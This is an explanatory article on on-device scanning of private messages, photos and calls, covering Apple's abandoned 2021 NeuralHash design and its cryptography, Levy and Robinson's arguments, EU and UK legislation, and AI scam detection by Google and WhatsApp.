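# On-device AI scanning of private messages, photos and calls

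## What on-device scanning is and who wants it

In on-device scanning, software on the user's own phone or computer automatically checks messages, photos or calls. Engineers also call this client-side scanning, especially when the system can report what it finds. The "client" is the user's device, as opposed to a company's server. Some of this software is already in everyday use. iPhones blur nude pictures that arrive on a child's phone, and some Android phones check calls for signs of fraud. The most disputed proposals would search everybody's private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child.

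The pressure for such searches comes from the spread of end-to-end encryption. The keys that unscramble a message exist only on the communicating devices (Internet Society, *Fact Sheet*, 2020), so the company carrying the message cannot read it. Without such encryption, a company can search what passes through its servers, and many do. In the United States, a company must report the CSAM it flags to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). End-to-end encryption prevents companies from searching messages on their servers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critical analysis by fourteen computer-security specialists, recounts that police and intelligence agencies have lobbied since 2018 to move the search onto the phone. The encrypted share of messaging has kept growing. In *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple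 and Android Chats* (May 2026), Klosowski welcomed the arrival of end-to-end encryption in RCS, the successor to SMS, for chats between iPhones and Android phones.

### Where a photo and a call are readable

Suppose Anna takes a photo and sends it to Ben through an encrypted app such as WhatsApp. Her camera saves the photo in a form that her gallery, and any app with permission, can open. When she presses "send", the app encrypts the photo so that only Ben's phone can decrypt it. The mobile network and WhatsApp's servers carry only scrambled data, so neither company can see the photo. Ben's app decrypts the photo, which is then as readable on his phone as it was on Anna's.

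Encryption therefore protects a photo while it travels between the phones, but not on either phone. A scanner can run when the camera takes the picture, just before the sender's app encrypts it, just after the recipient's app decrypts it, or when the phone copies it to a cloud backup. Abelson and colleagues point out that a scanner could also read notes the user never meant to send. Only one of the two phones needs a scanner. If Ben's phone scans what it receives, it scans Anna's photo too, whatever settings she has chosen.

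A phone call follows a similar route. The caller's microphone turns speech into data, a network carries the data, and the other phone turns it back into sound. If the call runs through an end-to-end encrypted app, only the two phones can recover the speech. In an ordinary mobile call the operator can recover it too, which makes traditional wiretaps possible. In both cases the speech is unencrypted on the phones themselves. Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page for its Pixel phones, describes software that analyses a call on the phone as it happens and alerts the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration if a scam seems likely. The phone beeps at the start and every few minutes to let the other party know that the feature is on. Google says the phone does not store the audio or a transcript, or send them anywhere.

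### What the software looks for

The oldest method compares pictures with a list of known illegal images. A body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirms that an image is illegal and adds its perceptual hash to the list. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that near-identical images get the same or a similar code. The phone computes the code of each picture and looks for a match. Resizing or re-saving a picture usually does not prevent a match. The company needs only the codes, not the images, which are illegal to possess in many countries. But the method finds only images already on the list. The list can also stay on a server, and the phone then sends each picture's code there. The Internet Society warns that whoever runs that server could then monitor what people send.

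A classifier is a model that scores content for whether it belongs to a category, such as nudity or fraud. Its developers train it on examples from inside and outside the category, so it can flag pictures that are not on any list. On children's devices, Apple's Communication Safety feature uses a classifier to blur pictures that show nudity or, since iOS 27, gore or violence. A match with a list means that somebody has already examined that picture, or one very like it, and found it illegal, but a high nudity score does not establish how old the person in the picture is or whether anyone has committed a crime.

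Fraud and grooming (an adult's approach to a child, often in text, with the aim of sexual abuse) are harder to catch, because each sentence may be harmless on its own. Counting suspicious words works badly. Abelson and colleagues describe a Europol list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and expected that on ordinary phones it would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. Newer systems use a small language or speech model that follows the conversation. On the Pixel 9 and later phones, Google uses Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. WhatsApp's Scam Alert does something similar for text. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported, and the model scores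 messages from people outside the user's contacts by their wording and the structure of the exchange (Meta, 2026).

Each of these detectors wrongly flags some innocent items, and the share it flags is called its false-positive rate. How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the phone does next.

### Warning, blocking and reporting

A flag can lead to a warning, a block or a report. Only the user sees a warning, and they may ignore it. A block stops the phone from taking, showing or sending the item. A report sends the flag or the content itself to a company, a clearing house or the police.

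The same detector can serve all of these purposes. Apple's nudity classifier blurs the picture and offers help, and Apple isn't notified when it finds something. The British government wants nudity detection to make such pictures impossible to open on a child's phone. A third design could use the same detection to send them to the police. The user can dismiss a mistaken warning with a tap, and a mistaken block stops a legitimate picture, but a mistaken report can put somebody's intimate photo in front of a stranger. However, a warning or a block doesn't bring an offender to anyone's attention. Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025), a paper written for policymakers, acknowledges that measures that stay between the users protect privacy better but limit prosecution and the safeguarding of victims.

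Some systems combine warning, blocking and reporting. Apple's blur is only a warning for a teenager, but it works as a block for a child under 13 if the family has set a parent's passcode, which the child then needs to open the picture. A child who receives a nude picture in iMessage can also report the sender to Apple, which reviews the picture and may pass it to the police. WhatsApp lets a user who has seen a warning report the chat. In both cases someone in the conversation decides to report it, as people could before scanners existed.

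Specialists disagree about how much the result of a scan should matter. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, which is about AI assistants rather than searches for crime, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) conclude that processing messages on the phone may be compatible with end-to-end encryption under certain conditions, including that such features should generally be off until the user turns them on. Abelson and colleagues say their objections apply whoever receives the notification, because a software update could widen what the scanner looks for, and somebody could reverse the policy that makes the result harmless today.

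### Who decides that the scanner runs

Some scanners run only if the user turns them on. WhatsApp downloads the Scam Alert model only after the user enables the feature, and Google's check on calls is off by default. The equivalent check on chat messages, however, is on by default, according to Google. Simons (2026), in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*, reported that Google Messages also has an optional mode that adds analysis in the cloud, so not every such check stays on the phone.

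A company can also impose scanning as a condition of its service. Apple announced such a design in 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud, and shelved it the next year. Lastly, a law can require it. UK ministers promised legislation to block nude images across the whole device unless the user proves they are an adult, in the September 2026 press release *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*. The IWF wants every service that adopts end-to-end encryption to also adopt "upload prevention", in which the phone compares each image with the list of known material and blocks any match from being sent. The IWF's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos* reports that 88% of surveyed UK adults want the government to require this.

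In the EU debate, "voluntary scanning" means scanning that the law permits and the company, rather than the user, chooses to do. An interim EU regulation permits it until 3 April 2028, except in end-to-end encrypted communications, as anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains. A detection order, by contrast, is an official order that requires a service to search for specified content.

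### How it differs from a wiretap

Investigators using a wiretap or search warrant first choose a person, normally because they suspect that person of something, and in many countries they must convince a judge before they read the person's data. A scanner that reports what it finds examines everyone's content first, and its flags determine who becomes a suspect. Abelson and colleagues therefore call this bulk interception, automated and spread across millions of devices, and argue that the law should treat it like wiretapping.

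Supporters answer that if nothing matches, little or no information leaves the phone, whereas an officer on a wiretap also hears the innocent parts of a conversation. Both descriptions are correct, but the original comparison is about how many people the software searches, while the supporters' answer is about how many people's messages another person sees. Supporters can add that a warrant served on an encrypted service no longer produces the messages, because the company cannot read them.

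The same line divides the EU institutions in their talks on a permanent child-protection regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control". Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported from leaked documents that the member states' governments want services to be free to scan all users, while the European Parliament would oblige them to scan users under suspicion. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported that in late November the Parliament was still insisting on a judge's permission. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, which the campaigner Breyer (2026) publicised on 1 December in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of the text, so for now they are arguing mostly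 about scanning on companies' servers, but scanning on phones raises the same question of whether to search people whom nobody suspects.

### The main systems and proposals

The table describes the situation in early December 2026. The information on the roll-out of WhatsApp's feature comes from Starks (2026), *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*, and that on the reach of Google's feature comes from Sharma (2026), *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*. The British entry on technology notices and the fate of Apple's 2021 design come from Martin (2026), *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The entry on the EU talks dates from 2 December, when Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that important points were still open six days before negotiations were due to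 end.

| System or proposal | Detector | Result | Who controls it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Communication Safety | Classifier for nudity, gore and violence | Blur and warning; parent's passcode under 13 | Parent; on by default under 18 | In use |
| Google Scam Detection for calls | Gemini Nano, or smaller models on older phones | Warning | User; off by default | On eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and some Samsung phones |
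| WhatsApp Scam Alert | Small text model | Warning | User; off by default | Full roll-out on 8 December, after a test phase from August |
| Apple's 2021 design | List of known CSAM | Report | Apple, for photos bound for iCloud | Shelved in 2022 |
| IWF upload prevention | List of known CSAM | Block | Government, by legal duty on encrypted services | Proposal |
| UK plan on nude images | Nudity detection | Block | Government; only a verified adult could lift the block | Legislation announced in September |
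| UK technology notice (Online Safety Act, section 121) | Any accredited tool for finding CSAM | Detection, including in private messages | The regulator, Ofcom | Power exists; no accredited tool announced |
| EU child-protection regulation | List of known CSAM; new material and grooming in dispute | Report | Companies by choice, or authorities by order | In negotiation; end-to-end encrypted content provisionally excluded |

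There are four positions on these designs. Supporters of detection and reporting want phones to search for illegal images and report them, because they see no other way to find such images on encrypted services. Supporters of warnings alone want the phone to alert its user to a likely scam or an unwanted picture and let the user decide what to do next. Supporters of blocking, including the British government and the IWF, want the phone to prevent people from taking, seeing or sending certain images. Opponents of suspicionless scanning want any search of private communications to start with a particular suspect, and the European Parliament would also require a judge's approval.

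## The case for detecting illegal images on the phone and reporting them

On services without end-to-end encryption, moderators usually check pictures that match a list of known illegal images, and the company reports confirmed cases to NCMEC, which passes them to the police. Supporters of detection and reporting want investigators to keep getting this evidence from encrypted services by having the phone compare pictures with the list. They argue that the company still couldn't read the messages of users whose pictures don't match.

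*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes the most detailed case for detecting and reporting illegal images on the phone. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency, GCHQ. They wrote in their own names and stressed that the paper was not government policy. Two months earlier, the European Commission had proposed a law along similar lines. It would have let a court or another independent authority order services, including encrypted ones, to search for known and new child sexual abuse material and for grooming.

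The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, proposes that phones only block known illegal images, not report them. In the *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), the IWF and ten companies and trade bodies warned that without a clear legal basis for scanning, fewer children would be safeguarded and fewer perpetrators held to account. The IWF issued the statement two days before an earlier EU permission for voluntary scanning ran out. The signatories do not believe that privacy and child protection conflict. One of them, Cyacomb, sells software for finding such images. The statement does not discuss scanning on phones.

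One argument for reporting is that victims are harmed when images of their abuse keep circulating. Levy and Robinson cite a survey of abuse survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in which 69% worried about being recognised by somebody who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised, online or in person. Blocking the images would also limit their circulation, but reporting them can lead the police to a child whom the sender is still abusing.

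Levy and Robinson also argue that the police need the content itself. Some opponents of scanning suggest that companies could instead look for suspicious patterns in metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The police would then receive a tip amounting to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", with no evidence behind it. In Levy and Robinson's view, no judge should grant a search warrant on that basis. If one did, officers would have to arrest the suspect, watch them or break into their phone to find out whether the tip was right. Each of these is more intrusive than a moderator reading part of one conversation.

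Levy and Robinson do not think users' own reports can fill the gap either. Offenders who trade images do not report each other, and children often stay silent because they feel ashamed, fear the abuser or do not yet realise that they are being abused. As evidence of public support, Levy and Robinson cite a 2021 survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries by ECPAT, a network of child-rights organisations. More than 75% considered the detection of child sexual abuse on a platform at least as important as their own privacy. The question was about platforms in general, and people might answer differently about their own phones.

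### Seven kinds of abuse

Levy and Robinson complain that the debate has focused on one problem, offenders sharing known images. They divide online child sexual abuse into seven "harm archetypes", and a scanner could do much more about some than about others.

| Kind of abuse | What happens | What a scanner on the phone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensual sharing between young people | Two minors send each other nude pictures | Warn them; the pictures are illegal, but the aim is education rather than prosecution |
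| Viral sharing | People pass on an abuse image in outrage or as a misplaced joke | Prompt recipients to report it, or match it with a list |
| Image sharing between offenders | Offenders already in contact exchange pictures and videos | Match known material, unless the offenders disable the scanner |
| Grooming | An adult, usually posing as a child, wins a child's trust | Warn the child; report a known abuse image |
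| Conversation between two offenders | They reassure each other and trade advice on avoiding detection | Little with an image list, because the evidence is mostly text |
| Conversation in offender groups | The same, with more openings for investigators to get in | Little with an image list |
| Live-streamed abuse to order | A viewer pays to watch and direct the abuse of a child, often abroad | Nothing with an image list; payments may give investigators a lead |

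A list of known images is therefore relevant to about half of these problems, and it is more useful for some of them than for others. Levy and Robinson are unsure that it adds much against viral sharing once the phone can recognise nude pictures of minors and prompt people to report them. They also expect some offenders who exchange images with each other to use altered apps that submit a harmless picture to the scanner and send the illegal one separately. But they argue that scanning would still catch the least careful offenders, perhaps before those offenders do something worse.

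Levy and Robinson's argument is strongest for grooming. Offenders often send a child an existing abuse picture, claiming to be the person in it, so that the child will send one back. The child has no reason to disable the scanner, so the child's phone can recognise the picture even if the offender has disabled scanning on his own. Levy and Robinson would have the phone end the conversation and send it to a moderator without asking the child, because illegal activity is then very likely and harm is close. They would also consider automatic reports when offenders exchange known images and when a groomer is about to meet a child. If a language model on the phone detects only possible grooming, the phone would warn the child but not the suspected adult, and the child could then decide whether to report the conversation.

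### Levy and Robinson's answer on privacy

Critics of phone scanning had raised three technical objections by 2022: someone could craft innocent pictures that trigger a match, someone could secretly add other images to the list of those to be detected, and offenders could switch the scanner off. Levy and Robinson accept that all three are possible, but reply to the first that a crafted picture would have to get past existing human checks by the company's moderator, the clearing house and the police before it harmed anybody.

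Levy and Robinson proposed using a Merkle tree to ensure that every search uses the same list. A Merkle tree condenses a long list into one short code, called the root, which changes if anyone adds, removes or alters an entry. The child-protection bodies would agree on a single list and publish its root. Each search would be tied to that root, so a search against a different list would fail. Independent auditors would still have to inspect samples to check that the pictures on the list are illegal, because the root can only show that everyone is using the same list. Levy and Robinson acknowledged that no single agreed list existed and that the law hindered such audits, but they thought both problems could be solved.

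They also sketch a way to keep the matching private. The phone would split the picture's data between several servers, so that no server held anything meaningful alone. The servers would then compute the perceptual hash together and compare it with the list, using secure multi-party computation. The messaging company would learn that an account had sent a known abuse image but not which image, while the child-protection bodies would learn which image had been sent but not which account sent it. The method protects innocent pictures only as long as the servers' operators do not combine their pieces of the data.

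Levy and Robinson say they have found no reason why phone scanning could not be safe in many situations. Their claim is about what engineers could build. They did not build the system themselves, and they call for a fuller security analysis. They concede that hackers could exploit flaws in the scanning code, that offenders could use a scanner to test which pictures are on the list, and that a mistaken grooming warning could damage an innocent person's relationships.

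Much of Levy and Robinson's dispute with Abelson and colleagues is about what encryption should guarantee. If only the sender and recipient may learn anything about a message, a scanner that sends out even one bit, "match" or "no match", breaks the guarantee. Levy and Robinson consider this an academic standard that no mass-market service meets, and would weigh how much information leaks against the harm that scanning prevents.

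### A search that can reveal only contraband

The technical proposals rest on a legal and moral argument. People object to searches mainly because the searcher sees private things that are none of the state's business. If a search could reveal only illegal goods, innocent people would seem to have nothing to lose.

US courts have accepted a version of this argument. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so its protection depends on what counts as a search. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had not conducted a search when they chemically tested white powder from a package, because the test could show whether the powder was cocaine and no other private fact. The Court had said much the same a year earlier about dogs that sniff luggage for drugs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the majority extended the reasoning to a dog that sniffed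 a car during a lawful traffic stop, because nobody has a right to possess what the dog detects.

Adler applied this reasoning to computers in *Cyberspace, general searches, and digital contraband*, a 1996 note in the *Yale Law Journal*. He imagined a "perfect search", in which a program looks through hundreds of millions of files across the internet and tells the authorities only where it has found contraband, such as child abuse videos. Perceptual hashing later made something like it feasible. In a more recent note, Kassotis describes hash matching as a yes-or-no method that can check billions of communications for contraband in seconds.

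Opponents of such a search cannot easily rely on privacy. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that a defendant would have to call the search unreasonable even though he very likely committed the crime and the police saw nobody else's data. That might persuade people in a drug possession case, but not in a murder case, and surely not in a child sexual abuse case either. The article adds that filtered searches may even intrude on privacy less overall than current investigative methods.

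Adler was not a supporter. He expected that the balancing test courts then used would give people little protection from a perfect search, and he concluded with values that weigh against such searches. In the past, he observed, limits on searches protected both private information and some freedom to resist the state's demands. Nobody had to decide which of the two the Constitution was meant to protect, because no search could threaten one without threatening the other.

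The argument also depends on whether the search reveals nothing else. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jacobsen*, the cocaine case, objected that the majority relied only on the test's narrow result and the assumption that nobody can reasonably expect privacy about that result. Justice Souter, dissenting in the 2005 U.S. Supreme Court case, questioned the accuracy of drug-sniffing dogs and called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". A dog's mistake leads officers to open a car boot full of lawful belongings, and a scanner's mistake may similarly lead a moderator to see a lawful private picture.

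Even a correct match can reveal more than the illegal picture. In Levy and Robinson's grooming design, the phone also sends the moderator the conversation. Sending it is defensible as evidence, but goes beyond a search that finds only contraband. A match may also expose a teenager's relationship. Young people in Britain can ask for a nude picture of themselves to be added to the list to stop it from spreading, and a scanner might then flag the copy on their own phone or the phone of the person they chose to send it to.

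The argument applies only to things that are illegal to possess. It fits a list of known abuse images well but a nudity classifier badly, since most nude pictures are legal. It hardly fits grooming detection, which requires guessing someone's intentions from ordinary conversation. The Commission's 2022 proposal covered all three kinds of detection, so the argument supports only part of it.

### How a picture becomes a code

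Ordinary cryptographic hashes, which programs use to check that a file has arrived intact, change completely if one pixel changes, so they can find only exact copies. A perceptual hash has to survive small changes, and there are two main ways to do this. PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft method that many companies run on their servers, gives an altered picture a similar code, and the server then checks whether the two codes are close enough. NeuralHash, which Apple developed for its 2021 system, aims to give the altered picture exactly the same code. Caudill (2021) points out that this makes matching simpler and lets it work under encryption, where it is much easier to test whether two codes are equal than to measure how similar they are.

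NeuralHash first uses a neural network to turn a picture into a long series of numbers that describe its visual features. It then reduces these numbers to a string of bits, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains. If each photo had only two numbers, it could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Three straight lines drawn across the sheet would then give the photo a three-bit code, with a 1 or a 0 for each line depending on which side the point is on. If a photo's code is 101, a slightly cropped copy would land close by, normally on the same side of every line, and get 101 too.

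If a photo lies very close to a line, a small change can push it across, and the system misses a picture that is on the list. An unrelated photo can also land in the same region as a listed one and match by accident. Drawing more lines makes the regions smaller, which reduces accidental matches but causes more misses. NeuralHash uses a neural network, but it does not classify pictures by what they show.

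### Apple's design of 2021

Apple announced its system in August 2021 and described it in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review (Apple, 2021). The system would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, at first only in the United States. It would not have scanned messages, or any photos if the user had turned iCloud Photos off. At the time, Apple held the encryption keys to ordinary iCloud photo libraries and could have scanned them on its servers, but it argued that its on-device design was more private.

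First, NCMEC and at least one child-safety organisation under a different government would each supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple would keep only the hashes that appeared on both lists, so one government could not add a picture by pressuring one organisation. Apple would then "blind" each hash, or scramble it with a secret key, and include the blinded list in every iPhone's operating system. Users could check in their settings that their copy matched the root code Apple had published.

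Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash and compare it with the blinded list using private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the others. The phone would use the photo's hash to pick an entry from the table of blinded hashes, then use that entry to help create an encryption key. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, explains the table and the blinding in more detail.

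The arithmetic, somewhat simplified, is short. Apple chooses a secret number a and stores each listed hash x as P = xᵃ. It also publishes a number g and its power gᵃ. For a photo with hash y, the phone picks random numbers b and c. It locks the result with the key S = Pᵇ · (gᵃ)ᶜ, which equals xᵃᵇ · gᵃᶜ, and sends Apple the number Q = yᵇ · gᶜ. Apple raises Q to its secret power a and gets yᵃᵇ · gᵃᶜ. If x and y are the same, this is the key, and Apple can open the lock. If they differ, Apple has a useless number. The phone cannot tell which of these will happen, because it does not have a. (The real calculation uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out a from xᵃ.)

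The locked package is called a safety voucher, and the phone uploads one with every photo. It contains the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. Each voucher has two layers of encryption. A match lets Apple open the outer layer, but the inner layer needs another key, which the phone has split into shares using threshold secret sharing. Each matching voucher gives Apple one share.

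In secret sharing, the secret is like the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is like a point on that line. You need two points to find that height, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can require 30 points. Apple would learn nothing about the key from 29 shares, but with 30 it could open every matching voucher on the account.

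Apple could still have counted the vouchers whose outer layer opened. To prevent this, the phone would occasionally replace a real voucher with a synthetic one containing only noise. Apple could not have told the two apart until the account passed the threshold.

After that, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent perceptual hash, meant to filter out pictures crafted to fool NeuralHash. Human reviewers would look at whatever remained. If they saw child sexual abuse, Apple would disable the account and send a report to NCMEC, though the user could appeal. Apple emphasised that reviewers would judge what the pictures showed rather than whether they matched the list. If somebody had secretly added a political cartoon to the list, reviewers would not report it unless somebody had pressured them too.

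| Who | Below the threshold | Once the account passes it |
|---|---|---|
| The user, or software on the phone | Cannot read the list or tell whether a photo matched | Still cannot tell; the user finds out if Apple disables the account |
| Apple | Receives vouchers, but cannot read them or count the real matches | Sees the number of matches and low-resolution copies of the matching photos |
| NCMEC | Receives nothing about the user | Receives a report if Apple's reviewers confirm abuse |
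| Other list providers | Receive nothing about the user | Receive nothing automatically |

The table shows what the scanner would have disclosed. This is a strong result for privacy and close to the search Adler imagined, although reviewers could still see innocent photos if 30 of them matched by mistake.

### Why Apple wanted 30 matches

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. It found none in a further test on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the rate in the first test.

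At one false match per million photos, a library of 100,000 innocent photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k false matches is very nearly e^(−0.1) × 0.1^k ÷ k!, a standard formula for rare events, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. If a billion people had libraries of that size, a system that acted on a single match would therefore flag about 95 million of them.

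The chance of at least 30 false matches is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³, which is effectively zero. Apple said it was aiming for a chance below one in a trillion for any account, and a threshold of eight matches would have met that target for this library. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one that existed. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 would meet the target even for a library of five million photos.

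PhotoDNA would have much less need for a threshold. Levy and Robinson know of large tests in which its false-positive rate was around one in 50 billion when nobody was trying to fool it. At that rate, about one in 500,000 libraries of 100,000 photos would contain a false match. The tests are private, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

These tiny probabilities depend on the errors being independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely. Errors in a photo library are not independent, because people take dozens of pictures of the same baby in the same bath, and a perceptual hash is designed to treat similar pictures alike. Suppose, as an extreme case, that false matches came only in groups of 30 similar photos, while the average error rate remained one in a million. The library would contain about 3,333 such groups, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The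 chance of reaching the threshold would then be about one in 300, instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

Real errors would lie somewhere between these two cases, and Apple's test does not show where. It measured how often single photos matched, but the chance of reaching the threshold depends on how often false matches cluster in one person's library. An attacker can also cause false matches deliberately by sending someone 30 crafted pictures, if that person then saves them to iCloud. The second hash and the human reviewers were meant to catch such cases. They make a false report unlikely, but the one-in-a-trillion figure is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds.

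### Why Apple abandoned the plan

Objections came within days. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) warned of significant consequences for users' privacy. A developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from an earlier iPhone system, and another user soon produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that it would not use this version, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The larger objection was that governments would demand searches for other things once the scanner was on every phone. In early September, Apple postponed the system, saying it wanted more time to collect opinions and make improvements.

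Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. At the same time, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which also prevents Apple from scanning the libraries of users who turn it on from its servers. In August 2023, Apple argued against the idea itself in a letter to Heat Initiative, a campaign that wanted the company to detect and report abuse images in iCloud. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages.

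Supporters can reply that Apple answered much of this in its 2021 security review, which described the two-country list, the audits and the human reviewers. Apple promised in the review to refuse any request to search for other material. It never released the system, so there is no record of whether these protections would have worked. The promise to refuse governments was a company policy that cryptography could not enforce. Levy and Robinson hoped to strengthen this part of the design by tying every search to a publicly audited list.

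In 2024 two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple, saying that images of their childhood abuse had circulated on iCloud for years. They argued that Apple knew of the problem and chose not to use available technology, pointing out that it had abandoned NeuralHash while extending encryption. They wanted to represent about 2,680 victims, claimed $32.8 billion in damages and asked the court to make Apple change iCloud, according to IT之家's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026), a Chinese news report. Apple told the court that it had dropped NeuralHash to avoid risks to its users' security and privacy.

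Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in July 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit accusing Apple of failing to stop CSAM on iCloud*). She relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post or store. She wrote that federal law does not require Apple to search for abuse images with existing technology or to develop new technology to find them. She therefore did not have to decide whether Apple's scanner would have worked or been safe.

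The judge wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. She had now dismissed the case twice, and the plaintiffs may not bring the same claims again. Their lawyer, James Marsh, said they were considering an appeal and agreed with the judge that Congress should do more. West Virginia's attorney general had filed a separate suit against Apple in February 2026 over abuse images on iCloud, and that case was still pending in mid-July.

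## The case for warning the user and telling nobody: fraud detection in calls and messages

Fraud detection looks for people trying to defraud the phone's owner and shows the result only to the owner, whereas Apple's abandoned scanner would have searched the phone for evidence against its owner. Supporters think this difference matters more than the fact that software reads the messages. Phones already process private messages to correct spelling, and private photos to make them searchable. Supporters argue that a model that analyses phone calls is no more of a threat, as long as it works only for the phone's owner and keeps nothing afterwards.

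Fraud also suits a warning better than most crimes do. The target wants protection and has no reason to switch the scanner off, unlike somebody who trades abuse images. A warning can also arrive during the conversation, while there is still time to act. Spam filters check a number before the conversation starts, and banks check a payment after the victim has decided to make it. In between, a caller claiming to be from the bank's security department may have half an hour to persuade the victim to move their savings. South Korean police recorded 854.5 billion won (about $600 million) in losses to voice phishing, or fraud by phone call, in 2024, according to *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA.

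### From the caller's voice to a warning

Pixel owners can turn on Google's Scam Detection, which uses a model to analyse the audio of phone calls. It never runs on calls with the owner's contacts. Google says it analyses other calls only if they "could potentially be scams", but doesn't explain how the phone picks them out. The phone beeps when the analysis begins.

Google's help page leaves out the steps in between, but GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) describes them for a similar app from the South Korean carrier LG Uplus. One small model detects when someone is speaking, and another turns the speech into text. A compact language model then classifies the conversation as likely fraud or not.

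When the Pixel's alert appears, the user can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". Google (2024) promised at the launch that the phone would store no audio or transcript. The software can still access the call's audio, because the phone must hold it in memory for a moment to analyse it.

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes an IT professional in California who took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address. When the warning appeared, he hung up, checked his banking app and found no fraudulent charge. The example illustrates the feature's purpose well, but Google selected it as a success story.

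Google's help page lists twelve countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Spain and the United Kingdom. Sharma's count of 15 markets suggests that the page is out of date. The feature works on the Pixel 6 and later in the US, and on the Pixel 9 and later elsewhere. Google has also brought it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the US. Farooqui (2026), in *Galaxy S27 Scam Detection feature may arrive on older phones too*, adds Samsung's latest folding phones. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*, reports signs in Google's software that Xiaomi phones will follow.

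### Text messages and other companies' apps

Google Messages checks for fraud only in conversations with people outside the user's contacts. This check is on by default, while the one for calls is off. Google's reason is that messages are already stored on the phone, while speech normally isn't. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves people who never open the settings without warnings during calls, when a fraudster can put the most pressure on them.

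The check on messages now works in more than 20 countries. On the newest phones in the US, Canada and the UK, an on-device Gemini model also looks for fake job offers and for "romance baiting", in which a fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before proposing an investment. If the user reports a conversation, the sender's details and recent messages go to Google and the phone carriers.

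Another Google feature marks a suspicious notification from another company's chat app as a "likely scam" before the user opens the app. The feature began on Pixels, and Simons reported in October that Honor, Motorola, OnePlus, Oppo, vivo, Xiaomi and other brands would get it worldwide. An encrypted app has to decrypt a message before it can show the text in a notification, so the phone's operating system can analyse that text without the messaging company's help. Unless the company keeps message text out of notifications, it can no longer promise that only the two users' chat apps process their messages.

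Unlike on-device detection, Google's optional cloud analysis sends message content off the phone. Google says the data stays in a sealed environment that even Google cannot see into, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*.

### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

Meta published the design of Scam Alert when testing began in August. The December release covers Android and iPhones, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026). It is limited to "countries where English is widely spoken", according to Williams's *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams* (2026), but WhatsApp has not listed them.

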